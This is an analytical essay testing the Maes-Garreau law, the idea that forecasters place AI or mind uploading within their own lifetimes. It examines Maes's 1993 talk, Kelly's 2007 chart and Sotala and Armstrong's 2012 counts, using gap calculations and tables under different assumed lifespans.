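# Testing the Maes-Garreau law: do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

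## What the law says and what a test of it has to measure

The Maes-Garreau law is the conjecture that people who look forward to a future technology mostly expect it to arrive in their lifetimes. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium. He named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Joel Garreau, a journalist who wrote *Radical Evolution*. Maes had noticed the pattern among colleagues who hoped to escape death by moving their minds into computers. Garreau thought it extended to any technology that people start to think is achievable.

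Most tests of the law concern a single technology, artificial intelligence that can match a human being. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have been predicting when it will arrive since 1950, and their dates often lie fifty years apart. If a forecaster's age strongly influenced the predicted date, the forecast would contain little information about when such AI will arrive. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argues that the law matters because wishful thinking is unrelated to when the AI will actually appear and so makes forecasts less accurate. The law is also one of the easier forms of wishful thinking to check, since a test needs little more than dated predictions and the predictors' birth years.

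### Two claims under one name

Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He put it at "n-1" of the person's life expectancy, or one year before their expected death. He then stated the law: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

Taken literally, Kelly's sentence is a modest claim, which we call the within-lifetime claim. A thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty conforms to it by naming any date in the next forty-nine years. The dates don't have to cluster within that period.

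Kelly makes a bolder claim a few paragraphs earlier in the same post. He wrote that the dates given by the colleagues Maes had observed seemed to "cluster right before the years they were expected to die". On this version, the thirty-year-old should predict a date about fifty years away and a seventy-year-old a date about ten years away. Later writers mostly took this end-of-life claim to be the law. AI Impacts describes people as placing exciting technologies toward the end of their lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions* (2012) says the technology is supposed to arrive "just within the lifetime of the predictor". *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) calls a prediction that lands on the exact end of the predictor's life a perfect example of the law.

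The stronger reading has persisted. Google DeepMind researchers, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), described the law as a strong bias among AI experts towards dating AI's arrival to the end of their own lives, and reported that Armstrong and Sotala had found no support for it. Armstrong and Sotala's paper tested that end-of-life claim, so someone who knows the law only from the DeepMind summary would mistake their result for a refutation of Kelly's conjecture. The main exception to their focus on the end-of-life claim is a simple count that Sotala made, in the discussion under Armstrong's post, of how many predicted dates fell inside and outside the predictors' lifetimes.

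Kelly's law also covers only "favorable" predictions, those about a technology the predictor would welcome, though tests of the law tend to ignore this limit. The law implies nothing about the dates given by people who dread a technology, since they have no wish to live to see it. A faithful test would sort predictions by attitude before counting them, but some are hard to classify. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, and that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the human era to end shortly afterwards and listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes, but he also called the dream of obedient superhuman machines a wonderful one, so careful readers could disagree about whether his prediction was favorable.

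Armstrong and Sotala labelled their predictors as experts or non-experts, but not as hopeful or fearful, and Kelly gathered every prediction of the singularity he could find. If fearful predictors give dates unrelated to their age, including them will weaken any pattern among the hopeful ones.

### The gap between the predicted date and the expected death

A test needs three numbers for each prediction: the predictor's age at the time, *a*; the number of years from then until the predicted date, *h*; and an assumed age at death, *L*. These give the gap, *G*, which is the predicted date minus the year in which the predictor expects to die.

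Suppose a person born in year *b* makes a prediction at age *a*. The calendar then reads *b + a*, the predicted date is *b + a + h*, and the expected year of death is *b + L*. The birth year cancels when we subtract:

*G = (b + a + h) − (b + L) = h + a − L*

The gap is negative if the person expects to live to see the event and positive if they expect to die first. Armstrong and Sotala's paper uses the same sign convention, but the graph in Armstrong's post shows life expectancy minus time to AI, which reverses the sign.

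Under the within-lifetime claim, *G* is at or below 0 for most predictions. Kelly's "n-1" would strictly make the limit −1, but forecasts of this kind are too rough for a year to matter. The condition is equivalent to *h ≤ L − a*, so the predicted wait can be any length up to the number of years the person has left.

Under the end-of-life claim, *G* is near 0, so the predicted wait equals its ceiling, *h = L − a*. With *L* at 80, people aged 25, 45 and 65 should predict waits of 55, 35 and 15 years. On a graph of predicted wait against age, the points should fall along a line that drops one year for each extra year of age.

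The within-lifetime claim can hold when the end-of-life claim fails. Suppose everyone, at every age, thinks AI is twenty years away. With *L* at 80, everybody up to the age of sixty then satisfies the within-lifetime claim, but the line on the graph is flat and only people close to sixty have a gap near 0. A flat line is therefore strong evidence against the end-of-life claim but hardly any evidence against the within-lifetime claim. Forecasters who never thought about their own deaths can also have a high share of negative gaps, as long as they are fairly young or their waits are fairly short.

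A test also has to define how close to 0 counts as "near." Armstrong and Sotala counted predictions within five years of the expected death, before or after. Kelly's phrase "right before" would include only small negative gaps. The broader window is reasonable because *L* is a guess.

Another difficulty is that the wait, *h*, exists only for people who name a date. Armstrong and Sotala worked from 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Someone who says machines will never think has no *h* and is left out. Armstrong said that such claims were common in the early days of computing but do not appear in his graphs. Counting them as infinite waits would have lowered the share of predictions that fall within a lifetime, though a denial is hardly a favourable prediction in Kelly's sense.

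### A worked example: Turing in 1950

Alan Turing made one of the earliest dated AI forecasts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. Armstrong and Sotala cite this forecast as a typical timeline prediction.

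Turing was born in 1912, so *a* is 38, *h* is 50 and the predicted date is 2000. The remaining value is *L*, for which Maes used seventy in a 1993 talk, Sotala used eighty, and Kelly used a hundred in the chart accompanying his post. The last column of the table covers a later forecast by Turing, discussed below.

| Assumed age at death (*L*) | Expected year of death | Gap for the 1950 forecast | Gap for the 1952 forecast |
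|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1982 | +18 | at least +70 |
| 80 | 1992 | +8 | at least +60 |
| 100 | 2012 | −12 | at least +40 |

On Maes's and Sotala's figures, Turing would have been expected to die before machines could play his game, so his forecast counts against the within-lifetime claim. On Kelly's figure it counts in favour. Only the assumed lifespan differs between the rows. The result for the end-of-life claim also depends on that assumption. All three gaps fall outside a five-year window, but an assumed lifespan of 88 would give a gap of exactly 0 and make Turing a perfect example of the law.

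The formula requires the age to which the predictor expected to live, which hardly anyone records. How long they actually lived is irrelevant. Turing died in 1954, at 41, but that should not count against a forecast he made at 38. Even a standard life expectancy needs adjusting for people who have already outlived it. Sotala assumed that anyone older than eighty would die at their current age. He called this fix "somewhat ugly" and said he knew of nothing better short of looking up actuarial tables for each age and year.

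Kelly's own post shows how easily the value of *L* can change. He gave the Baby Boom generation, born about 1950, an expected life span of about 80 years, which would end around 2030. But he then placed that generation's Maes-Garreau point at 2040, a year to which he had just assigned several grand forecasts, including the average date for the singularity. For a person born in 1950, a forecast of 2040 has a gap of +10 if *L* is 80, 0 if *L* is 90, and −10 if *L* is 100, the value he used for his chart.

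Adding ten years to *L* takes ten years off every gap in a dataset, so any count of gaps depends on an arbitrary choice of *L*. If the checker assumes the same *L* for everyone, the slope of predicted wait against age doesn't depend on that choice, because changing *L* moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A test based on the relation between age and wait therefore doesn't need an assumed lifespan, but it provides little evidence about the within-lifetime claim.

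### Which event the prediction is about

Turing's forecasts also show that the choice of event can matter more than the choice of lifespan. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he considered a harder form of his game, with no questions barred. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance at it, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. That puts the date at 2052 or later, so the gap is at least +40 even if *L* is a hundred. Counting Turing as having predicted AI by 2000 means using the five-minute test instead of the unrestricted one.

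Forecasts of human-level AI, the event that most tests of the law use, have the same problem. AI Impacts (2014) defines it as AI that can reproduce, approximately, everything a human can do, and lists ambiguities in this definition, such as whether a machine that matched a human worker at a cost of ten billion dollars a year would qualify. Armstrong and Sotala meant a machine capable of human-comparable cognitive performance. The large surveys of AI researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not they are used.

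These differences can outweigh everything else in the formula. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a single 2023 survey produced a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that people deploy the machines. For a 40-year-old respondent who held both views and expected to live to 80, the gap would be −16 years for the first and +53 for the second. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording the question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed, which makes a five-year window around the expected death look narrow.

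In Vinge's usage, the singularity is the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than human, after which progress is too fast for existing ways of predicting the future to work. He insisted that matching human ability was not enough. He thought the singularity could come from a thinking computer, from large networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the human brain. A forecaster could consistently expect the singularity by one of the last three routes while expecting human-level AI later or never.

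Uploading, which Kelly calls downloading, means copying a person's mind into a computer, where it could in principle move from one generation of hardware to the next without end. This was the technology Maes's colleagues cared about. According to Kelly, uploading itself looked remote, but they supposed that the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop it at once, so they needed to survive only until the singularity.

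A forecaster may give a different date to each step from machines that match people, to machines that surpass them, to a technology that could keep a person from dying. AI Impacts notes that uploading and the singularity might fairly directly save somebody's life, while human-level AI does not appear to. If hope of survival leads people to predict earlier dates, the effect should be strongest for uploading, and a test that uses dates for human-level AI could miss it.

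Using a forecaster's date for human-level AI in place of a date for the singularity matters more the longer the forecaster expects the delay between them to be. Vinge expected superhuman machines shortly after human-level ones, and AI Impacts considers it likely that the first human-level system will in practice already be superhuman. For a forecaster who shares these views, the two dates are nearly the same, and the test loses little accuracy by using the first. For one who expects decades between them, a gap of 0 for human-level AI means dying long before the singularity, too early to be saved by it.

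## Pattie Maes's 1993 talk and Kevin Kelly's 2007 chart

In June 1993 Pattie Maes gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, Austria. Most of what is known about its content comes from Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who heard it and had employed Maes as a postdoctoral researcher. He described the talk about a decade later in his book *Flesh and Machines*, and Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage.

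By Brooks's account, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted the downloading of consciousness into silicon. She plotted the date each of them gave alongside the year that person would turn seventy, and the years "matched up for each of them". Brooks joked that they all expected to be "remarkably lucky" in when they were born.

If the match was exact, every gap in Maes's data was 0 for an assumed lifespan of seventy years. The same dates would give gaps of −10 for a lifespan of eighty and −30 for a lifespan of a hundred. Her result would therefore support the within-lifetime claim under all three assumptions, but it would support the end-of-life claim only if her predictors expected to die at about seventy. People who have reached middle age can usually expect to live longer than that.

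According to The Technium, Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. The number of people in the plot, their ages and the closeness of the match are therefore lost, and the result's significance depends on them. Suppose three forecasters, born in 1945, 1950 and 1955, all read the same articles and named 2020 without considering their own deaths. They would turn seventy in 2015, 2020 and 2025, so every prediction would fall within five years of a perfect match. Shared reading would be a much weaker explanation if the plot had also included a 28-year-old who named 2035 and a 68-year-old who named 1995.

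### What the festival's records confirm

The festival's papers support the setting of Brooks's story but don't mention the events in it. Ars Electronica's programme booklet, *The 8th Day* (1993), lists Maes on a panel called "The Desire for Immortality" on the morning of 16 June. The panel's subtitle included cloning, cosmetics and cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later). The booklet names the speakers but doesn't give the titles of their talks.

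Another speaker, Larry Yeager of Apple Computer, held the hope that Maes was discussing. The booklet introduces the panel with his remark that he was drawn to artificial life because "just before I die" he would like to copy his entire consciousness onto a computer and live on inside the chips. This is a wish about timing and names no year, so it can't count as a prediction for or against the law.

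Maes and Brooks both appeared in a session on robots that afternoon, so Brooks was probably there to hear her in the morning. Kelly was also on the programme, as moderator of a symposium on artificial life two days earlier. But when he wrote about Maes's talk in 2007, he relied on Brooks's passage for its content.

The festival also published a catalogue of essays, *Genetic Art* (Ars Electronica, 1993). Its contents page lists pieces on longer life by three members of the immortality panel, including one titled "Can we outlive Methuselah?", but not "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Maes's contribution, *Building Artificial Creatures* (1993), belongs to the robots session. It describes software animals on a large screen that respond to a person's gestures, and does not mention uploading.

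Brooks and Kelly also differ slightly on whom Maes studied. Brooks refers to people who had made public predictions, wherever they worked, while Kelly starts with a group of her colleagues at MIT, so the two groups may have overlapped only in part. Kelly adds that the colleagues who were counting on the singularity were all men. Maes suggested that women might feel less need for immortality in silicon because pregnancy and birth already give them a more physical experience of copying themselves. She offered no data for this hypothesis. If she was right, a pattern driven by hope of survival should be weaker among women, and a test that combined men and women would understate it among men.

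Despite its gaps, Maes's plot had an advantage over most of the later tests because her predictors gave dates for uploading itself. Any effect of hope should be strongest there, and many of them presumably welcomed uploading. But the idea came from this plot, so it needs to be checked on a different set of people.

### Garreau's wider version

Joel Garreau noticed the same hope among believers in the singularity while reporting for *Radical Evolution*. He extended the idea to other technologies and, at least in Kelly's summary, made it less specific. Maes had found dates that matched a particular age, while Garreau suggested only that people tend to expect a technology in the near future, within their own lifespan, once it starts to look achievable.

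The law's two versions correspond roughly to the two people it is named after. The story of predicted dates bunched just before the predictors' deaths comes from Maes, while Kelly's formal wording is closer to Garreau.

Garreau's version is also easier to explain without reference to death. People seldom predict a date for a technology until somebody has shown a plausible route to it, and a technology with a plausible route is more likely to seem thirty years away than two hundred. Most predicted dates would then fall within the lifetimes of most forecasters, even if none of them cared about living to see the result. Separating this effect from wishful thinking would require comparing technologies that people look forward to with technologies that seem equally achievable but that few people want. Kelly did not make this comparison, and he acknowledged that he had not researched many predictions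 outside the singularity to confirm the general law.

### Kelly's count

By 2007 many more people had published dates for the singularity. With a researcher's help, Kelly gathered all the predictions he could find and charted them against the predictors' birth dates. He reported that "in half of the cases" the predicted date fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. He thought this was particularly true of predictions from the previous fifty years, but he gave no separate figure for them.

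Kelly presented the result as confirmation and wrote that Maes and Garreau were "onto something". It is weak support even for the within-lifetime claim, because his law concerns "most" favourable predictions and he found only half. He also reached half only by assuming a very generous lifespan. Assuming a shorter one cannot raise the share, so at eighty it must be half or less.

The result is more damaging to the end-of-life claim. If half the predictors would see the singularity by living to a hundred, the other half named dates after their hundredth birthdays. Assuming a lifespan of eighty, those dates fall more than 20 years after the predictors' expected deaths, far outside the five-year window that Armstrong and Sotala later used. If this group's dates had matched age seventy, as Maes found for hers, every date would have fallen about thirty years before the predictor's hundredth birthday.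 So Kelly's chart, the first attempt to repeat Maes's exercise on people whose names are known, did not reproduce her result.

Kelly also had no baseline for his figure of one half. If everyone on the chart had simply adopted Vinge's thirty-year forecast, all those aged seventy or under would have counted in favour of the within-lifetime claim. Half looks low by comparison, which suggests that many of Kelly's predictors expected long waits.

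Kelly's list was also short enough to fit on one chart with everybody's name, so a share based on it is imprecise. If seventy per cent of all singularity predictors expected to live to see it, a random sample of twenty would still show a share of half or less about one time in twenty, and a random sample of ten about one time in seven. Kelly's figure therefore doesn't rule out a modest majority, but it doesn't provide evidence of one either.

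### How much depends on living to a hundred

Whether Ray Kurzweil's prediction falls within his lifetime depends on the lifespan assumed for him. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil, an inventor and writer born in 1948, predicts the singularity for 2045, when he would be 97. According to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, he based that date on extrapolating hardware to the point where it computes radically more than all human minds together.

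The table lists him with three others from the chart: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who helped found the Singularity Institute; and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The dates come from Kelly's chart, and several of them misrepresent the person's view.

| Predictor and year of birth | Date on Kelly's chart | Age at that date | Gap if lifespan is 80 | Gap if lifespan is 100 |
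|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1973 | 2004 | 31 | −49 | −69 |
| Yudkowsky, 1979 | 2005 | 26 | −54 | −74 |
| Kurzweil, 1948 | 2045 | 97 | +17 | −3 |
| Minsky, 1927 | 2070 | 143 | +63 | +43 |

Kurzweil is the only one of the four whose result depends on the assumed lifespan. His prediction counts against both claims if we assume a lifespan of eighty, but with a lifespan of a hundred it supports the within-lifetime claim and fits the end-of-life claim almost perfectly, since its date falls three years before his assumed death. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's predictions satisfy the within-lifetime claim on either figure, but they are very far from the end-of-life claim because both men would have been young when the singularity arrived.

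Assuming a long lifespan may be reasonable in Kurzweil's case, since someone who expects medicine to advance rapidly may sincerely expect to live past a hundred. Kelly himself hoped that people would extend their lives far enough to reach the singularity. But the law becomes meaningless if the assumed lifespan is too long, because a person who expects to live indefinitely can name any date and still expect to be alive then. A lifespan that suits Kurzweil will also be wrong for a predictor who expected no such advances, so applying it to everyone may count predictions as fitting the law even when the predictors didn't expect to live to see them come true.

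Kurzweil's entry also depends on which of his dates is used. He gave 2045 for a threshold in total computing power, but he expected the emulation of human brains, and medicine able to keep people alive much longer, in the 2030s. The earlier date is the important one for someone who hopes to survive, and Kurzweil would be between 82 and 91 at that point. If he lives to 100, his gap is between −18 and −9, which is inside his lifetime but no longer close to its end. If he lives to 80, it is between +2 and +11.

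### Where the dates came from

Kelly gave no references for the dates on his chart. In a 2009 online discussion of the post, a critic who knew the views of several people on the chart went through their entries and concluded that the data were too poor to trust.

The main complaint was that the chart reduced a wide range of possible dates to a single year. It had Bostrom predicting a singularity for 2004, but he had spread his probability broadly over the twenty-first century and left a good deal of it for later. Yudkowsky's 2005 was the low end of a range that ran to 2020. He had made that range by widening his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, until earlier or later dates seemed unlikely, and he later abandoned it. The date for the economist Robin Hanson bore little relation to what he had published, and the chart misspelled his name.

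The chart treated Minsky differently from the others. He had once said that the most likely wait for the singularity was between 5 and 500 years. If Kelly's researcher had used the low end of that range, as with Yudkowsky, the chart would have shown Minsky expecting the singularity before he turned 100. Instead it gave 2070, when he would have been 143.

These errors are serious, but they don't all favour the law. Correcting Minsky's entry to the low end of his range would add a prediction within a lifetime, while correcting it to the high end wouldn't change the count. Every year in Yudkowsky's range falls before his forty-second birthday, so that mistake doesn't affect the count either. Only Bostrom's entry favours the law, because a single early year leaves out the probability he gave to dates after his death. The criticism shows that the true share of within-lifetime predictions is unknown,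 but not that it was lower.

The direction of the bias is clearer for the end-of-life claim. Using the low end of a young person's range produces a large negative gap, as the table shows for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so a chart of such dates would tend to miss any bunching just before death.

### Who was missing from the chart

The critic also asked why Turing and I. J. Good were absent. Good, a British mathematician and wartime colleague of Turing's, had written in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. They were probably left out because Kelly's researcher searched for "singularity", a word that neither man used in this sense. Leaving out Turing is defensible, since he did not describe the runaway change that the word implies.

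Including Turing's and Good's forecasts would have helped Kelly. Both fall within the predictor's lifetime if we assume a lifespan of 100 years. With a lifespan of 80, both fall outside it, but Good would have been 84 in 2000, so his forecast misses by only four years. That would make it one of the few early forecasts to land within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Other omissions probably had the opposite effect. The critic named the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the biologist Richard Dawkins, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the astronomer Martin Rees as people who expected superintelligent AI eventually, but well after their own deaths. A search for people predicting when "the singularity" would happen was unlikely to find any of them.

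This problem would remain even if every date on the chart were right. People who think a singularity is twenty years away write books and give interviews, while those who think it is more than a century away have little reason to write about it now and seldom appear in a collection of striking public statements. A researcher who gathers published predictions will therefore find too many predictions of an early singularity, which fall within the predictor's lifetime unless the predictor is old. Maes's sample had the same weakness because it consisted of people who had publicly predicted uploading.

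This kind of selection can create artificial support for the within-lifetime claim. It is less likely to produce Maes's match, because removing people who predict long waits does not make older people name earlier dates than younger people. If her data had survived and her predictors had varied widely in age, her plot would have been harder to dismiss on these grounds than Kelly's count.

### A better study

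The same critic proposed three changes. One was for surveys to stop using single years and instead ask people to assign probabilities to different periods, or to give an interval that they were 80 per cent sure contained the start or completion of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design better machines.

For example, a forecaster who is 40 in 2009 might expect to die at 80, in 2049. She gives a 10 per cent chance of the event by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2060. If a checker records the early date, her gap is −19 and she supports the within-lifetime claim. If the checker records the middle date, her gap is +11 and she counts against it. If her probability is spread evenly between 2030 and 2060, she thinks she has about a 35 per cent chance of living to see the event. This figure uses both of her dates, while each gap uses only one. Under this measure, the within-lifetime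 claim is that most forecasters put their own chances of living to see the event above 50 per cent.

Another proposal was to e-mail the survey to living people and ask for their estimates instead of picking years out of their writings. That would have prevented most of the errors above. The researcher could also have asked how long each person expected to live, which Maes and Kelly both had to assume. But the survey would have left out people who had died, and so missed the older forecasts that show whether the pattern has lasted.

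Finally, the critic wanted the respondents chosen by some other standard, such as knowledge of AI, and pointed to AI@50, a 2006 conference that marked fifty years of the field. Its organisers had polled the participants electronically on when human-level AI would arrive. Such a poll puts the same question to people who expect to wait two hundred years and people who expect to wait twenty. Conference participants are also a selected group, since people who think a field is going nowhere tend to leave it, but this distorts the sample less than searching for the word "singularity" does.

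The writer who had brought Kelly's post into the discussion welcomed the criticism. They thought someone had pointed out a possible bias and collected basic data that made it plausible, so the natural next step was a more thorough inspection. They were surprised by the earlier silence. They also had a personal reason to care, because they had realised that their own predicted date for uploading was close to the end of their expected life. The date was in fact ten or twenty years after that, which is too late for either version of the law. The writer was right that a quick and faulty check can justify a better one, but Kelly's chart supported the suspected bias less than the reply assumed, because so many of its dates fell after the predictor's hundredth birthday.

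In a later exchange on the same question, people connected with the Singularity Institute informally compared predictions by age. Among those they had sampled, the young did not seem to name systematically later dates than the old, which is evidence against the end-of-life claim. They gave no figures, however, and they described influences that could hide a real effect. Many older researchers had lived through the collapse of the 1980s AI boom and had moved their dates later as a result. Some avoided public predictions altogether, for fear of raising expectations the field could not meet. Younger people who chose to work on human-level AI tended to be those who thought it was close. These influences would lengthen the waits predicted by the old and shorten those predicted by the young, the reverse of what the law predicts, so they could mask a moderate tendency to place AI within one's own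 lifetime.

Researchers at the Singularity Institute later built a larger collection by searching the literature systematically. Armstrong and Sotala gave each dated forecast in it a single "median AI" date. This avoided taking the low end of each forecast, but it still reduced every forecaster's uncertainty to one year.

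## The 2012 counts by Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong

Anyone could check the Singularity Institute's collection, now usually called the MIRI dataset, which was not true of Kelly's chart. Luke Muehlhauser and the institute commissioned and paid for the work. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and gathered the predictions, Kaj Sotala categorised them, and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the dated ones into numbers. In August 2012, Armstrong released two copies of the spreadsheet in *AI timeline prediction data*, one with his own dates and one without. He encouraged readers to work out their own dates from the second copy, and to settle their rules before they began.

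Of the 257 entries, 95 gave something that Armstrong could read as a date for human-level AI. The other 162 included philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Very few of the 95 gave a year with a 50 per cent probability attached. Some gave ranges, some were surveys, and some concerned child-like or superintelligent machines. Armstrong reduced each one to a single "median" date, and admitted that this took "somewhat arbitrary choices and judgement calls". The gap depends directly on that date, so his rules affect any test of the law.

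### From statements to dates

When a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, rounded down. When a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent likelihood, he used that year. Phrases like "within thirty years" or "during this century" can describe either a range or a deadline, so he read extracts from the sources and decided case by case.

Armstrong's reading of a phrase could determine how a prediction counted. Suppose a 30-year-old wrote in 2000 that AI would arrive during this century, and expected to live to 80. If Armstrong read the phrase as a range, the midpoint would be 2050, the gap would be 0, and her prediction would fit the end-of-life claim exactly. If he read it as a deadline, the date would be 2100, the gap would be +50, and her prediction would count against both claims. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes that group's later, edited version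 of the collection, gives a similar example. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably don't mean dates fifty years apart, but the midpoint rule can separate them by that much. If the forecaster meant a deadline, the rule makes the date too early, which favors the within-lifetime claim.

When a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. A date for partial AI is probably too early for human-level AI, and a date for superintelligence too late, but he thought no correction was needed because the list contained roughly equal, small numbers of each. This is a fair argument about the average gap, but it is weaker for a test that looks for a cluster, because errors in both directions spread the points out and would blur a real cluster around zero. When somebody at the 2012 Singularity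 Summit asked whether he had filtered predictions by definition, Armstrong replied that he had kept anything close to human-level AI, mainly because there was so little data.

The choice of event can also change whether a person's prediction fits the end-of-life claim. Kurzweil wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, which Armstrong and Sotala cite as a prediction clear enough to use unchanged. If we assume that Kurzweil, born in 1948, expected to live to 80, the gap is +1 year, which fits the claim almost exactly. The singularity date on Kelly's chart missed by 17 years.

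Each survey counted as one prediction, dated by its median expert's answer. Since a survey has no age, it was presumably left out of the tests described below. A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that this rule discarded useful data. Armstrong had found no predictions before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away, but the commenter remembered a survey from the 1970s or 1980s in which some experts had done so. Splitting surveys into individual answers would have recovered those predictions and allowed a comparison between people who volunteered a prediction and people who gave one only when asked. Armstrong agreed that the analysis could be improved.

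### Sotala's calculation

Armstrong wrote the first version of his post believing that the dataset did not include the predictors' ages. He guessed that most of them were not yet in their fifties or sixties, and concluded that a majority probably expected AI before they died. Oddly, he took this as evidence against the law. Such a majority would have confirmed the law as Kelly worded it, and counts against the law only if the law is read as the end-of-life claim.

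Sotala replied that the ages did exist, in a file Armstrong hadn't been looking at, and did the calculation himself in the comments under *AI timeline predictions*. He kept every prediction of human-level AI where either the predictor's age was on record or the predicted date was so late that the predictor would obviously be dead by then. At another commenter's suggestion, he assumed that everyone would live to 80, and he checked whether each predicted date came before the expected death. It did for 31 predictions and did not for 34, so 48 per cent of the 65 fell within the predictor's lifetime. (He also gave the total as 66, but his two groups add up to 65.)

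Because several people appeared more than once, Sotala repeated the count using only each person's earliest prediction, which left 46. The predicted date fell within the predictor's lifetime in 19 of these and afterwards in 27, so the share within the predictor's lifetime fell to 41 per cent.

Sotala's two counts differ by 19 entries, which are the later predictions of people who made more than one. Of those 19, 12 fell within the predictor's lifetime. People who repeatedly predicted AI in print more often expected to see it. The same kind of selection weakened Kelly's chart, and it can inflate the within-lifetime share in any collection that counts statements instead of people.

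Another reader then asked how many predictions were close to the limit, since that was what the law was mainly about. To answer, Sotala computed the gap between each person's predicted date and their expected death. He kept the assumed lifespan of 80, adjusted for people who were already older, and again used only first predictions, because repeats would have given too much weight to very few people. The table groups the 37 gaps he published by size.

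| Predicted date | Gaps, in years | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 years before the expected death | −41, −41, −39 | 3 |
| 6 to 30 years before it | −28, −26, −24, −20, −18, −12, −10, −10, −9, −8, −8, −7 | 12 |
| Within five years of it | −5, 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 | 6 |
| 6 to 30 years after it | 8, 9, 11, 16, 19, 20, 30 | 7 |
| More than 30 years after it | 34, 51, 51, 52, 59, 75, 82, 96, 184 | 9 |

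The single +8 is probably Turing's, since his 1950 forecast gives that value under this rule. Sotala judged by eye that the values looked "pretty evenly distributed". Six of the 37 values, or 16 per cent, are within five years of zero, and Armstrong added that percentage to his post. He also wrote that most of the data seemed to be decades away from zero. That is a slight overstatement, since 18 of the values are at least twenty years from zero, but a typical prediction was still 19 years from the predictor's expected death.

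The values stretch much further above zero than below it. A person's gap can't be more negative than the number of years they have left, but they can place AI any number of years after their death. The eight largest values, from 51 upwards, all imply waits of more than fifty years, whatever the predictor's age. Armstrong found no waits that long before the 1990s, so these predictions must all date from then or later. Earlier doubters mostly called AI impossible and are missing from the list.

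Sotala also plotted the gap against the predictor's age, and noted that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes. He thought this made sense, and it does if people of all ages expect AI in a similar number of years. If people instead predicted AI near the end of their own lives, this age difference should not appear, because the young and the old would both have gaps near zero.

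### Nine missing people

Sotala's yes-or-no count covered 46 people, but his list of gaps has 37 values. He did not explain why nine are missing.

The most likely reason is that the two calculations needed different information. A person with no recorded birth year could still enter the yes-or-no count if their date was far enough away, but Sotala couldn't compute a gap for them. If so, most of the nine missing people should have predicted AI after their own deaths. The earlier count had 27 such people and the list has 19 positive values, or 21 counting the two zeros, so eight or six of the nine were in this group.

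Armstrong's own entry also fits this explanation. The dataset includes his 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, a date he disowned when he released the data. For anyone aged 80 or under, a 200-year wait gives a gap of 120 plus the predictor's age. The only gap on the list that is large enough is +184, which would make Armstrong 64 in 2007, but he was decades younger. His prediction is therefore not among the 37, although it is the kind that Sotala's second condition would have let into the yes-or-no count.

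The explanation is incomplete, because one to three of the missing people had predicted AI within their lifetimes, and Sotala must have known or estimated their ages to say so. He may have corrected or dropped a few entries between comments.

Leaving out nine people has a small effect on each claim. Anyone who predicted AI so late that they would obviously be dead by then can't have a gap near zero. If all nine had gaps far from zero, the share whose dates fell within five years of their expected death would be 6 out of 46, or 13 per cent, instead of 16 per cent. The list of 37 also makes the share who predicted AI within their lifetimes look larger than it was in the full group of 46.

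### Changing the assumed lifespan

Sotala published every value, so we can check how much his result depends on assuming that people expected to live to 80. The counts in the table could be off by one or two, because Sotala had already assumed a longer lifespan for people over 80.

| Assumed age at death | Predictions at or before expected death | Predictions within five years of it |
|---|---|---|
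| 80 | 18 of 37 (49%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| 85 | 21 of 37 (57%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 90 | 23 of 37 (62%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |
| 100 | 27 of 37 (73%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |

The share of predictors who expected AI within their own lifetimes rises with the lifespan we assume. At 80 years the predictors split almost evenly, and at 90 a clear majority expected to live to see AI. At Kelly's figure of 100, the share is 73 per cent, well above the half that Kelly found on his own chart. It would still be 59 per cent (27 out of 46) if all nine missing people had placed AI beyond their hundredth birthdays. Sotala's data therefore support Kelly's conjecture better than Kelly's own data did if we accept Kelly's very generous lifespan, but they narrowly fail to support it with a lifespan of 80. An educated person of fifty could reasonably expect to reach their mid-eighties, which is close to the point where the answer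 changes.

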